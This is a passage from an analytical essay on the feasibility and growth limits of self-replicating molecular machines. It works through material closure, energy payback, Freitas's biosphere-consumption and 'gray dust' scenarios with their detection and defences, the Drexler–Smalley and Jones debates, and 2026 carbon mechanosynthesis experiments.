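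The Center's view seems more realistic, since a microscopic chemical plant would need its own filters, catalysts and waste disposal. But a group that wanted to be independent could put a full-size chemical plant next to the nanofactory instead. Companies already capture carbon dioxide from air, and industrial chemists can turn it into fuels such as methanol.

The nanofactory would then have to make the chemical plant too. According to *Are self replicating machines feasible*, a self-replicating factory must make all its parts and all the tools that make those parts. Equipment for handling raw material adds to that list. Drexler also expected that an efficient nanofactory would need different mechanisms for different input materials, so one that used air, seawater and sand would need several sets.

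NASA ran into this problem in a 1980 study of a factory on the Moon that would copy itself from lunar soil. The study team, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, explained that a designer fills each gap in production by adding another machine, but building that machine may create new gaps. Freitas and Merkle compare the task to writing a sentence that correctly counts its own letters. Changing "four" to "five" to fix one count adds an i, a v and an e, and removes an o, a u and an r, which makes other counts wrong.

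### How much air is in a kilogram of carbon?

Air is the most widely available raw material, but its carbon is very thin. Carbon dioxide makes up about 425 molecules in every million. A cubic metre of air at ordinary temperature and pressure contains about 42 moles of gas (a mole is a fixed number of molecules), and a mole of carbon weighs 12 grams. So each cubic metre holds

42 × 425/1,000,000 × 12 = 0.21 grams of carbon

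A machine would have to process roughly 5,000 cubic metres of air to collect a kilogram of carbon, even if it caught every molecule of carbon dioxide. That much air would fill a cube 17 metres on each side and weighs about six tonnes.

To make a kilogram of diamond an hour from carbon dioxide in the air, a factory would have to draw in about 1.4 cubic metres of air per second. A light breeze through an opening one metre square would supply that much. If the factory captured only half of the carbon dioxide, it would need twice as much air. A desktop nanofactory might therefore need an air intake larger than itself, but ordinary fans could supply enough air.

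Very small machines would not need a fan. Freitas calculated how quickly a floating sphere with a radius of a thousandth of a millimetre could gather the elements for a copy of itself. He assumed that binding sites cover a tenth of its surface and catch 1% of the right molecules that hit them. His published table gives 0.9 seconds for nitrogen and 12,300 seconds for carbon, so he concluded that carbon would limit how fast the sphere could gather its materials.

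These times appear to be a thousand times too long. His formula, with the values he lists, gives about 12 seconds for carbon and less than a thousandth of a second for nitrogen. Carbon still takes some 14,000 times as long as nitrogen, but at 12 seconds a solar-powered machine would run short of energy long before carbon. The low concentration of carbon dioxide in air is therefore a weaker objection to air-fed replicators than the paper suggests.

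The time an object needs to collect its own weight from the air rises in proportion to its radius, because a larger object has less surface for its weight. At the same rate, a solid ball with a radius of ten centimetres would need about two weeks, and only if the air around it were continually replaced. A large factory would have to blow air through its interior or spread itself out thinly.

Plants have thin, spread-out leaves, and carbon dioxide drifts into them through tiny pores. An enzyme then attaches the carbon dioxide to a sugar. Leaves contain a great deal of this enzyme because it handles only a few molecules per second and sometimes picks up oxygen instead. While the pores are open, water also escapes, often hundreds of molecules for each molecule of carbon dioxide the plant keeps.

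According to figures that Freitas cites, land plants fix an average of 0.43 kilograms of carbon per square metre per year. At that rate, a square metre of vegetation would take more than two years to collect one kilogram, and collecting a kilogram every hour would take about two hectares, or nearly three football pitches. Machines might do much better, because plants have to cope with winter and drought and use sunlight inefficiently. Plants show that a system can copy itself from air, water and soil without any suppliers, but they need a lot of space to do it.

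### Scarcer elements

Plants also need about a dozen elements from the soil, including phosphorus and iron. Freitas checked whether three published designs for molecular machine parts (a motion controller, a gas pump and a gear) had similar needs. He compared their composition by weight with that of the Earth's crust and that of the human body, which he used to represent living things in general.

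| Element | Machine parts | Human body | Earth's crust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon | 20–58% | 23% | 0.03% |
| Silicon | 4–53% | 0.03% | 28% |
| Nitrogen | 4–25% | 1.3% | 0.005% |
| Phosphorus | 0–9% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Sulphur | 4–8% | 0.2% | 0.05% |

No single source suits these parts. Living matter is rich in carbon but has almost no silicon, while rock is rich in silicon but has almost no carbon. The worst case is sulphur, which makes up 8% of the part that needs the most of it. A machine of the same composition as that part would have to digest about 41 kilograms of living matter for each kilogram of itself. If it digested at a fixed rate, copying would take about 41 times as long as it would with raw material that matched its composition exactly. By the same reasoning, nitrogen could slow copying 19-fold, unless the machine could split nitrogen molecules from the air.

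In the open ocean, a lack of iron often limits the growth of plankton even though they have plenty of water, light and carbon, and getting more of the common elements does not help them grow.

Freitas expected that better designs could avoid most of the shortages. Carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen already make up 91% of the motion controller, and he thought it would be very difficult, though possible in theory, to build a replicator almost entirely from these four elements. Hal Finney doubted even that in a mailing-list message, *Re: Freitas on Gray Goo* (2000), because most fairly large designs included some heavier atoms and many of the reactions in *Nanosystems* used additional elements. The later assembler supports both views, because it shows that the amount of other elements can be tiny, but even this very simple design contained 60 silicon and tin atoms.

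The elements that a stationary machine needs may also be far apart. The forum post *Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators* makes this point about other planets. A machine designed for the average composition of Mars might land on a plain of nearly pure silica, many kilometres from the iron and water it needs. It would then need some way to ship materials, which leads to the post's question of why anyone with "roads, trucks and factories" would still bother with the "nano" part.

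A commenter there replied that a machine could store many designs as data and build whichever one suited the place. This helps when several materials can do the same job, but a design that uses local silica for its frame may still need a little of a material the site lacks. On Earth, a seashore with air, seawater and sand would supply many of the materials needed, as Moore saw. For the rest, a group would have to run its own mines and transport, or buy from someone who did.

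### The last one per cent

Closure is usually a matter of degree, and a machine with a high percentage of closure may still be unable to copy itself without special supplies. For each copy, the assembler of Freitas and Merkle must take in 60 atoms of silicon and tin, out of about 204 million atoms in all. They propose supplying these in specially made molecules, added to the octane in trace amounts. The assembler would need only about a dozen of these molecules during a copying cycle of a million seconds (twelve days), but without them it could not make tool tips for its copy.

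The assembler would also depend on outside equipment. Freitas and Merkle explain that it gets its power and instructions from pressure pulses, like Merkle's 1999 design, and that a sound generator next to the chamber produces them. The assembler does not build the generator or the chamber, and it does not make its own acetylene. So a machine can make nearly all of its own structure and still be unable to operate outside the laboratory.

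The 1980 NASA study separated three questions that a single percentage combines: whether the system can make every kind of part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A system that falls short on any of these cannot sustain its growth on its own.

Yudkowsky's example of a machine that makes 99% of itself but still needs one expensive chip shows how much the missing part can matter. Suppose that each machine could copy itself in a day, and that a supplier delivers 1,000 chips a day. Starting from one machine, the group would have 1,024 after ten days. From then on it could add only 1,000 machines a day, however fast they worked:

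machines after 30 days = 1,024 + 20 × 1,000 = 21,024

With unlimited chips there would be about a billion. With a limited supply, the doubling would give way to steady growth at the rate the supplier delivered chips, and growth would stop if deliveries stopped.

Raising closure from 99% to 99.9% would not free the group from its suppliers if each machine still needed one chip. It would reduce the weight of material the group had to buy, which matters a great deal in space. Freitas and Merkle quote an estimate that 96% closure in making solar cells on the Moon would cut the weight of shipments from Earth by a factor of 25, but the factory would still need those shipments.

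How easily a group could do without its supplier depends on which part is missing. One gram of tin is enough for about 660 kilograms of the assemblers that Freitas and Merkle designed, so a group could store all the tin it was likely to need, though a chemist would have to put it into the right molecules. Modern chips are also light enough to store, but the group could not make more without a chip plant or a nanofactory good enough to replace one. It might accept a slower, cruder chip that it could make itself. Its machines would then work less well but could keep multiplying.

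A stockpile runs out quickly when the machines double every day. With a million chips in reserve, the group in the example could keep doubling for only about ten more days before it had to wait for the supplier again.

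## How fast could the machines multiply before energy or heat stopped them?

A group that had solved its parts problem would still have to power its machines, and the machines would have to build the power supply too. An energy source's payback time is how long it takes to yield the energy used to build it. If a solar collector has a payback time of one year, its output cannot provide the energy to build a second one in less than a year, however fast the assembly arms move.

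### Energy payback time

For a thin layer of machinery lying in the sun,

payback time = mass per m² × energy per kg ÷ useful power per m²

Making a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide, for example, takes at least 33 million joules, according to Freitas, which is roughly the heat the diamond would release if burned. A sunny site receives about 200 watts of sunlight per square metre, averaged over day and night, and a good solar cell converts about a quarter of that, or 50 watts, into electricity.

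A diamond layer one micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) thick weighs 3.5 grams per square metre, so

0.0035 × 33,000,000 ÷ 50 = 2,310 seconds

or about 40 minutes. A layer 100 micrometres thick, like a sheet of paper, has a hundred times the mass and takes about 2.7 days. If every new patch of the layer starts work at once, growth compounds continuously and the doubling time is 69% of the payback time, which gives 27 minutes for the thin layer and 1.9 days for the thick one.

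These are idealised lower bounds, which assume that the layer wastes no energy, has carbon ready to use and contains no arms or computers. The layer also couldn't be pure diamond, because diamond is transparent and would let most of the sunlight through. The 50 watts is an average, so the thin layer would grow several times faster at noon and not at all at night.

The amount of energy the machines waste makes a large difference to how fast they could multiply. Freitas assumed that a molecular machine would use 100 megajoules for each kilogram it built, while Phoenix cautiously allowed 500 megajoules per kilogram for his nanofactory.

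| Energy used per kilogram | Payback, 1 micrometre | Payback, 100 micrometres |
|---|---|---|
| 33 megajoules (minimum) | 39 minutes | 2.7 days |
| 100 megajoules (Freitas) | 1.9 hours | 8 days |
| 500 megajoules (Phoenix) | 10 hours | 41 days |

If a kilogram of Drexler's arms built their own mass of diamond from carbon dioxide every ten seconds, they would need at least 3.3 megawatts. That would take 66,000 square metres of the one-micrometre layer, which would weigh about 230 kilograms. The arms could build a copy of themselves in ten seconds, but would then need more than half an hour to build the collectors to run it. Arms that worked ten times faster would need ten times as many collectors, so building the collectors would take just as long.

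A nanofactory that runs on acetylene avoids part of this limit because acetylene contains a lot of chemical energy. But the gas supply would have to double each time the factory doubled.

### A power system that pays for itself in days

A real solar power system needs more than a collector. In 2026, Damon Binder, a physicist at the funder Coefficient Giving, calculated what a fast-growing one would need. His calculation assumes plenty of robot labour and leaves out molecular nanotechnology. It is part of a series, which he discussed in an interview with the research group Forethought, on an industrial explosion, meaning very fast growth of physical production once automated machines build more automated machines.

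Present-day silicon panels take about a year to return the energy used to make them. Most of their weight is there to help them survive 25 years outdoors, which is unnecessary in an economy that doubles every few weeks. Binder therefore designed the lightest version of each component that should last one year. He then listed each component's materials and multiplied the mass of each material by the energy industry now uses to produce a kilogram of it.

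Robots would unroll his panel, a plastic film like the sheeting farmers lay over crops, and staple it to the ground. Two layers of perovskite, each half a micrometre thick, absorb the light. The panel weighs about 100 grams per square metre, and the plastic accounts for about half of the energy needed to make the panel. The panel alone would generate as much energy as its manufacture uses in a little over a day.

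Building the rest of the system also takes energy. Copper cables collect the current, converters raise the voltage, iron-air batteries store power for the night, and aluminium lines carry it to the factories. With storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission included, the system takes about 10 days to generate the energy used to build it. That would fall to 3.4 days if industry could make every material with the least energy that thermodynamics allows.

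Binder then added the energy needed to build the factories. An aluminium smelting cell takes about 2.6 million megajoules to build, and the aluminium it makes in a year takes about 62 million. If the cell runs for decades, the cost of building it hardly matters. But when an economy grows at a rate g per day, the average age of its machines is only 1/g days, so each has had little time to spread its building cost over its output. Faster growth therefore lengthens the payback time. For the system with storage and long-distance lines, Binder found

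payback time = 10.4 + 154g days

The growth rate cannot exceed one divided by the payback time, so at the limit

g × (10.4 + 154g) = 1

which gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days. Allowing for the time it takes to process materials, build the factories and heat up the furnaces raises this to 16 days.

| System | Energy payback | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|
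| No storage or long-distance lines | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Storage, no long-distance lines | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Storage and 1,000 km of lines | 10.4 days | 16 days |

Slow transport lengthens the doubling time less than one might expect. Even with a twelve-day delay on every link in the supply chain, all of Binder's designs still double in between about ten days and a month. When he replaced his lightweight factories with ones as heavy as those in the present economy, the doubling time for the long-distance system rose from 13 days to 32, not counting transport delays.

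The result depends on unproven parts. Companies don't yet make this kind of perovskite cell on a large scale, and researchers have run one of the battery catalysts for only hundreds of hours, while Binder needs it to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the perovskite contains, are enough for only around 100 terawatts, or five to six times the power the world uses now. Binder thinks seawater could supply more iodine and a different design could avoid caesium.

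His calculation also covers only how fast the energy supply could grow. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than plastic film, and he thinks their production could grow more slowly.

Binder argues that nanotechnology would not escape these costs just by being small. If it stored power overnight and sent it across a country, it too would take weeks to double, because its batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds and its wires would still have resistance. A system that did everything where the sunlight falls would be an exception. Its main limit would be the thickness of the collectors, and Binder says energy costs alone cannot rule out doubling in several days.

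"Several days" seems cautious for such a system. Binder's own panel collects nearly as much energy in one day as it takes to build, and a bare layer a micrometre thick could collect enough in hours, even with a lot of waste. But a layer that thin would have little protection from rain, dust and ultraviolet light. It would also have to contain the machinery that gathers carbon and builds the next layer, which leaves less room for absorbing light.

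### What algae and duckweed can do

Some organisms already work locally in this way, including cyanobacteria, single cells that live on light, carbon dioxide and dissolved minerals. *Synechococcus elongatus UTEX 2973, a fast growing cyanobacterial chassis for biosynthesis* reports a strain that doubled in 1.9 hours under continuous light at 41°C, in gas with 3% carbon dioxide, about 70 times the share in ordinary air. A more common laboratory species takes five to six hours even with extra carbon dioxide, according to the 2026 review *Toward Sustainability*. Many algae take ten to twenty hours.

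Duckweed, a tiny plant that floats on ponds, is slower. *The World Smallest Plants (Wolffia Sp.) as Potential Species* gives a fastest doubling time of 29.3 hours under controlled conditions. *Duckweed (Wolffia globosa, Wolffia arrhiza, and Lemna minor) as novel therapeutic food* gives a doubling time of about four to five days in open water.

A commenter on the forum post *the industrial explosion* used duckweed to argue that no hard physical law makes solar panels take a year to generate the energy used to make them, when a day or two might be enough. The commenter is right about the physics, but duckweed doubles quickly because so little energy goes into each plant, and it stores energy much more slowly than a panel produces it. In controlled conditions, duckweed grows by 86 to 160 grams per square metre per day, and about 96% of that is water. The dry part stores roughly one watt per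 square metre, a fiftieth of what a good solar cell yields.

None of these organisms supplies electricity to a factory or builds anything stiff enough to serve as a machine tool, and a nanofactory would need much more energy than they do for each kilogram it built.

Light would also limit solar-powered machines, which could grow exponentially only while they had unshaded ground to spread over. Duckweed similarly stops doubling once it covers a pond, because a second layer would lie in the shade of the first.

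### Machines that eat living things

Plants store energy from years of sunlight, so a machine that consumed them could use energy it had not collected itself. Freitas puts the recoverable energy in living matter at about 100 megajoules per square metre of land, as much as a 50-watt collector yields in 23 days. Rock is a much poorer source, since the heat rising from the Earth's interior averages only 0.05 watts per square metre.

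In his 2000 paper, Freitas calculated how quickly replicators could turn all living matter into copies of themselves, a process he called "global ecophagy". His basic replicator has 70 million atoms, two arms of Drexler's design and a simple computer, and it copies itself in 100 seconds. If nothing slowed the copying, its descendants would convert the world's five trillion tonnes of living matter in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours.

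Replicators released from a single site could not spread that fast, because a typical wind of ten metres per second would take about a month to carry them across the whole world. Somebody who placed them at 10,000 sites beforehand could cut that to about six hours.

Waste heat is harder to avoid. A planet loses heat to space by radiation, which rises with the fourth power of its temperature, so machines that release heat faster must make the surface hotter. Freitas compared the heat from the last doubling with the rate at which a warmer Earth could lose it:

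time for last doubling = heat released ÷ (heat radiated − sunlight absorbed)

At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling would take about 20 months if the surface warmed by only 4°C, or about four months if the average temperature rose by 19°C, to 27°C. The earlier doublings produce less heat and take less time, so Freitas doubled the time for the 19°C case to get a total of about seven months. He gives 20 months as the total for the 4°C case, but the same rule would make it more than three years.

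Heat would limit the machines long before they became common. In the seven-month case, the limit sets in when they amount to 0.001% of the mass of living matter, with about 17 doublings still to go. If they multiplied much faster, they would burn their food, because air conducts heat badly. Freitas roughly estimates that if they ate everything in about three hours, the temperature would differ by 7,000°C across a centimetre of still air around the leaves.

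The seven-month estimate depends heavily on how much energy the machines waste. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that machines using 100 megajoules per kilogram would be less efficient than ordinary vegetation, which uses about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon it fixes. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, the seven months would shrink to about three weeks. Finney also thought the 20-month case absurd, since people would notice the loss of New York before a rise in the average temperature.

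Freitas's own figures also suggest that seven months is too long. He estimates that burning the whole biosphere would release about 10²³ joules, but the machines in the seven-month case give off about ten times as much. They could get the rest only from sunlight, which would have warmed the ground anyway, so only the biosphere's energy would add heat. At 27°C, the Earth could radiate that away in about three weeks. The heat limit is therefore closer to Finney's figure, though machines as wasteful as Freitas assumed might run out of energy before they had consumed the whole biosphere.

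Freitas considered two slower ways to start. "Gray plankton" would grow on the seabed, using methane and dissolved carbon dioxide, before moving onto land. These sources hold more than ten times as much carbon as all living things. "Gray lichens" would build themselves from silicon, aluminium and other elements in rock, which are plentiful, but would depend on sunlight for energy. Even if they covered all land and captured 30% of the visible light for eight hours a day, they would need about 2.6 years to equal the mass of living matter.

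### How long would it take to darken the sky?

The fastest of Freitas's solar-powered cases is "gray dust", airborne machines that take their carbon from the air. Later accounts differ on whether the dust would take two days or three to black out the sky. The online material for *If Anyone Builds It* gives "less than three days" and adds that the machines would consume the entire biosphere.

Freitas calculated that the dust, starting from a single machine, would take 2.0 days to reach a combined cross-section equal to the Earth's surface. He ignored the time it would need to spread. The dust feeds on carbon dioxide rather than the biosphere, and by then it would have used no more than about 0.2% of the carbon in the air, although plants would soon begin to die in the dark. Because the machines would shade one another from then on, they would grow at a constant rate and need another 72 days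 to use up the remaining carbon.

The two-day estimate uses a rounded replication time of 46 minutes, but for a machine of this size Freitas's formula gives times from one hour in strong sunlight to four hours in weak sunlight. At those rates, darkening the sky would take 2.7 to 11 days. The longer estimate is probably more realistic, because the strong-sunlight figure doesn't account for night.

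Most of each machine is shielding against ultraviolet light. Freitas started with a working core 59 nanometres in radius and wrapped it in about 215 nanometres of graphite. He needed so much because he followed *Nanosystems* in assuming that a single broken bond would disable the machine, an assumption Yudkowsky and Soares call false in a footnote. Drexler had made it to be cautious, since a design that works under harsh assumptions should also work under milder ones. But in an estimate of how fast a dangerous machine could grow, it makes the danger look smaller. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Freitas's result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, and that the true limit might be anywhere from three hours to thirty days.

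They are right about the direction of the error, but the shield matters less than the three-hour figure suggests. Every 45 nanometres of graphite cuts the ultraviolet light about a hundredfold, so a much tougher machine would still need a shield almost as thick. By Freitas's formulas, machines that could survive 100 broken bonds would darken the sky in about 1.6 days instead of 2.0, and machines that could survive 10,000 would take about 1.2 days.

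With no shield, the time to make one copy would fall to about 11 hours. But by Freitas's figures, ultraviolet light would break some 450,000 bonds in each machine during that time, so the machine would need to repair itself constantly. Cutting the time to three hours would take a further improvement of almost fourfold, for example in the solar cells, which he assumed to be only 10% efficient.

Three hours is also too short for dust that starts in one place to spread around the world. It would have to travel at more than five times the speed of sound to reach the far side, and half the world would be in darkness. Thirty days is easier to believe because the wind would take about that long to carry the machines everywhere.

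The footnote also applies the correction to the wrong case. Yudkowsky and Soares give their range for consuming the biosphere, but only the dust has a shield. The main limit on Freitas's biosphere-eating machine is waste heat.

### Would anyone notice in time?

Freitas concluded that early detection looks possible in every case he examined. Satellites could watch for patches of unusual heat, and thermometers near the seabed could detect gray plankton before it had used a billionth of the carbon available to it. He recommended continuous infrared surveillance of the Earth's surface, research into defences, and an immediate moratorium on building free-foraging artificial replicators.

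The dust would give the least warning. Instruments can detect a 1% drop in sunlight, but Freitas calculates that the sky would be fully dark only 3.5 hours later. Particle counters might give about 14 hours' warning if they could recognise the machines when their total mass was a hundred-millionth of its final value.

Freitas proposes defending with a net with holes less than half a micrometre wide, which nanorobots would carry down through the atmosphere. Each of a million launch sites would need about 88 kilograms of robots. One sweep would take about 24 hours, longer than either warning. A 15-minute sweep might be possible, but would need 10,000 times as much net. Freitas points out that the defenders could still catch up after the sky went dark, because the dust would no longer be growing exponentially.

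Finney doubted that detecting such machines would make them easy to stop. To protect life on land and in the sea, Freitas proposed about 10²¹ monitoring robots that would enter every plant and animal cell on Earth about once a year. Finney noted that this defense would be among the most advanced uses of nanotechnology imaginable, while the attacking machines in the same paper use energy less efficiently than a plant. In their later survey, Freitas and Merkle still considered countermeasures feasible but said they would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

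The defence therefore has to exist before the attack. Freitas assumed that both sides would have equally good technology and that the defenders would have built their robots in advance. Neither assumption would hold if the attacker were the first to have nanotechnology.

### Seventy doublings

Everything that humans have made and still use, from roads and buildings to phones, weighs about 1.1 trillion tonnes. One milligram of machines would reach that mass after about 70 doublings, since 2⁷⁰ is about 1.2 × 10²¹. The table shows how long this would take at three speeds, and the average power needed during the last doubling at the minimum energy of 33 megajoules per kilogram.

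| Doubling time | Time for 70 doublings | Power during the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 3 days | 29 times all the sunlight that reaches Earth |
| One week | 16 months | 17% of that sunlight |
| One year | 70 years | 0.3% of that sunlight |

Machines that doubled in number every hour could not keep up that rate for 70 hours. If they were spread evenly over all the land on Earth and collected 50 watts from every square metre, they would run short of sunlight after about 60 doublings, or two and a half days, when they weighed around a billion tonnes. From then on they could add only about 230,000 tonnes per second, and would need another eight weeks to reach the 1.1 trillion tonnes that 70 doublings would have produced. If they were made of diamond and took all their carbon from the air, they would also run out of carbon before reaching that mass, because the atmosphere contains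 only about 0.9 trillion tonnes of it.

With weekly doubling, only the last few doublings would run into the same limit. Yearly doubling would stay well within it, although the last year would take about 30 times the power the world uses today.

The size of the first machine matters much more when growth is slow. Starting with a tonne instead of a milligram saves 30 doublings, or a little over a day if the machines double every hour and 30 years if they double every year.

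## Can such machines be built, and how quickly could AI develop them?

All these growth rates assume a working machine, and nobody has built one. Physics might rule such machines out. If it allows them, engineers still need a way to get from today's tools to the first working machine, which could take anything from a few years to more than a century. People often confuse these issues and treat an argument that such machines are possible as a forecast that they will arrive soon.

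### Smalley against Drexler

The best-known dispute about the physics was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for the discovery of fullerenes, which are cage-like molecules of carbon. In 2001 Smalley argued that an assembler could not work, for two reasons. He thought it would need a separate "finger" to control each atom in a reaction, and the fingers would not all fit because they would be made of atoms too. He also thought the fingers would stick to the atoms they held and be unable to let go.

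*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) introduces the letters in which the two men debated whether such machines could be built. Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers that grip individual atoms. Atoms in a molecule stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine only has to hold the molecule in the right position. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without gripping every atom.

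Smalley accepted the point about enzymes but said that they work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. He asked whether Drexler knew of an enzyme-like chemistry that needed no water. Drexler answered that his factory would contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms would bring the molecules together, and the machine would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react.

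In his last letter, Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but thought it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path as they rearrange, and a robot arm controls only a few of their possible movements. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

This objection was stronger than the one about fingers because it applied to what Drexler had actually proposed. Settling it required experiments rather than letters, since someone had to push molecules together and count how often the intended reaction occurred.

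### Would stiff machines work at this scale?

The physicist Richard Jones, who wrote *Soft Machines*, thought that sophisticated molecular machines were possible but that Drexler had chosen the wrong kind. In *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004), Jones described the problems a tiny submarine would face in water. At that scale, the water would behave like an extremely thick liquid. Molecules would hit the submarine from all sides and shake it, its parts would constantly bend, and it would probably stick to the first surface it touched.

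Living cells use these conditions. Their components drift until they meet and stick together, and proteins work by changing shape. Jones argued that evolution had adapted life to the physics of this scale over billions of years, so engineers should copy its soft materials and methods. He called Drexler's approach of building stiff machines "the least likely to deliver results", though he did not think the machines broke any physical law.

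Drexler complained to Jones by email that natural selection had never acted on machines that work without water, so the success of soft machines in cells did not show that they were the best possible. Jones conceded on his blog that a design can only be optimal for a particular environment. He would not rule out diamond machines in an extremely good vacuum at 3 kelvin (three degrees above absolute zero), but he was more interested in what works in water at room temperature, partly because medicine is likely to be an important use.

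A reader objected that Drexler's calculations were for room temperature and that a machine could be dry inside even if its outer surface was wet. Jones replied that proteins in the body would coat the surface and clog the valves. This is a serious problem for a medical robot but a much smaller one for a nanofactory, which could sit in a dry room and take in purified gas.

Jones also framed his doubts as research questions in *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology*. One was whether the parts would keep their shape. Atoms at a clean surface often rearrange themselves, and some small diamond clusters end up with an outer layer of graphite-like carbon. A gear a few nanometres wide is nearly all surface, so its teeth might not keep the shape they were designed to have.

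Another was heat. Drexler had made the arm in his design thick to hold its tip steady, but Jones pointed out that its mountings and every other part of the machine would wobble too. He wanted to see simulations of a fairly complex mechanism with everything shaking at once. He also reported that, where a direct comparison was possible, simulations of sliding diamond surfaces had given much more friction than *Nanosystems* estimated.

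Jones found the power supply and the vacuum system too sketchy to judge. Drexler's electric motor depends on electrons jumping across tiny gaps, and the current changes exponentially with the width of the gap, so a slight wobble would change the current a great deal. The factory would also need a valve that let in its feedstock but kept out essentially all water and oxygen. Cells have selective pumps, but a cell can survive when they let the wrong molecules through.

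None of this shows that the machines are impossible. Jones wrote that he would reject a $50 million proposal to develop them but award $2 million for preliminary studies of the questions he had raised. That seems a fair judgement of designs that existed only on paper.

A US government review, the National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), reached a similar position. It found no fundamental physical barrier to patterning a surface atom by atom. If the smallest features on chips kept halving in size every five years, the industry would reach the atomic scale in about 40 years. The review also gave a counterexample to Smalley's claim about water. The protein complex that releases oxygen in photosynthesis works in a non-watery region with a very strong electric field.

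According to the review, molecular machines would need very low error rates, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency to make large objects. Open Philanthropy reports that the committee found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations but did not trust them as a forecast. It concluded that the attainable reactions, error rates, speeds and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It wanted experiments that would supply "ground truth for abstract models", according to Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

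Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive, saying it had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. But it gave the subject only two pages and cited little beyond the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper and one chemist's opinion.

The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow instructions and build other molecular machines, but not that a stiff machine could do so in a vacuum, with a much wider range of materials and 50,000 times as fast. Nobody has shown that such a machine would perform as Drexler calculated, though no reviewer has shown that it is impossible.

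### From xenon atoms to carbon chains

The laboratory record begins in 1989, when researchers spelled out the IBM logo by dragging xenon atoms across a cold metal surface. The atoms were only weakly attached, so moving them did not involve making or breaking chemical bonds, as building a molecule would. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois used the current from a microscope tip to knock chosen hydrogen atoms off silicon, and in 2004 researchers in Australia used that method to put single phosphorus atoms at selected sites in a silicon crystal. By then other researchers had used a microscope to carry out every step of a simple organic reaction.

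Freitas and Merkle wanted to build with carbon on diamond. In the early 2000s they started the Nanofactory Collaboration, which planned to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. Most of the work was computer simulation. One of their proposed tools held a pair of carbon atoms between two germanium atoms and was supposed to leave the pair on a diamond surface. In the first simulations it failed four times out of five because the carbon came away with the tool. In a later, more detailed simulation, it worked every time.

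Only one experimental group joined them, led by the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. It began work in 2008 and spent ten months on diamond, but got only a few poor images. A microscope tip loses its atomic shape when it touches something as hard as diamond, and the researchers then had to move it to a piece of metal, repair it and bring it back. The simulations had not included this problem. The group switched to silicon because they could usually restore the tip on the spot, and had more success. Moriarty said in 2023 that nobody had yet assembled even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe.

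The situation changed on a very small scale in 2026, when Cowie, Deimert and colleagues placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon and then built more carbon on top of them (*Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, 2026). The team, which includes Freitas and Merkle, works at CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa.

Their microscope is upside down. Normally a sharp metal tip moves over a flat sample, and nobody knows exactly how the atoms at the end of the tip are arranged. Here the tools are identical molecules standing on a silicon wafer, and the workpiece is a flat silicon chip above them. Each tool is a small diamond-like cage with three legs, and a germanium atom at the top of the cage holds two carbon atoms. An iodine atom caps the carbon to stop it reacting too early.

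To place one pair of carbon atoms, the researchers

1. knock two hydrogen atoms off the workpiece with pulses of voltage, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms;
2. remove the iodine cap from a tool, well away from the building site;
3. line up the tool with the site and switch off the voltage;
4. bring the two together and pull them apart again, going 0.05 nanometres closer each time and taking an image after each attempt, until the image changes.

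When the carbon touches the silicon, they bond. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair tips over and attaches to the other reactive silicon atom as well. The researchers then move to a fresh tool. The voltage is off during the reaction, so mechanical force drives it, as it would in Drexler's factory.

They repeated this until they had drawn an X with nine pairs, or 18 carbon atoms. They also added a pair to one already in place, making a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. In a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) tried the same tool on bare silicon and used a modified one to pull silicon atoms out.

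| Operation | Temperature | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair on hydrogen-covered silicon | 4 K | 184 of 197 (93%) |
| Place a second pair beside it | 4 K | 71 of 73 (97%) |
| Extend one of the two pairs to four atoms | 4 K | 45 of 49 (92%) |
| Extend the other pair | 4 K | 27 of 32 (84%) |
| Place a carbon pair on bare silicon | 4 K | 107 of 197 (54%) |
| Remove a silicon atom with the modified tool | 4 K | 63 of 63 |
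| Remove a silicon atom with the modified tool | 77 K | 100 of 100 |

These results bear on Smalley's last letter. The researchers pushed two molecular objects together along a straight line, with no liquid and no enzyme, and usually got the reaction they wanted, but on bare silicon they got it only about half the time. The hydrogen atoms around the site made much of the difference, because they left the carbon with few other places to attach. So Smalley was right that the surrounding atoms have to guide the reaction, but a well-prepared surface can guide it. Drexler had written that neighbouring groups of atoms could do this. The list of reactions is still short, as Smalley predicted.

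Jones's objections hold up better. The carbon was placed in an extreme vacuum at 4 kelvin, almost the conditions under which Jones had been willing to believe in Drexler's machines. Surfaces also rearranged themselves, as he had warned. When Blue and colleagues removed two neighbouring silicon atoms from adjacent rows, the atoms left behind paired up in a new position. The carbon pairs were much more stable and stayed in place for days to weeks, though only at 4 kelvin.

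### How far is this from a working arm?

Errors multiply as a structure grows. If each step succeeds with probability p, the chance that n steps in a row all succeed is

pⁿ

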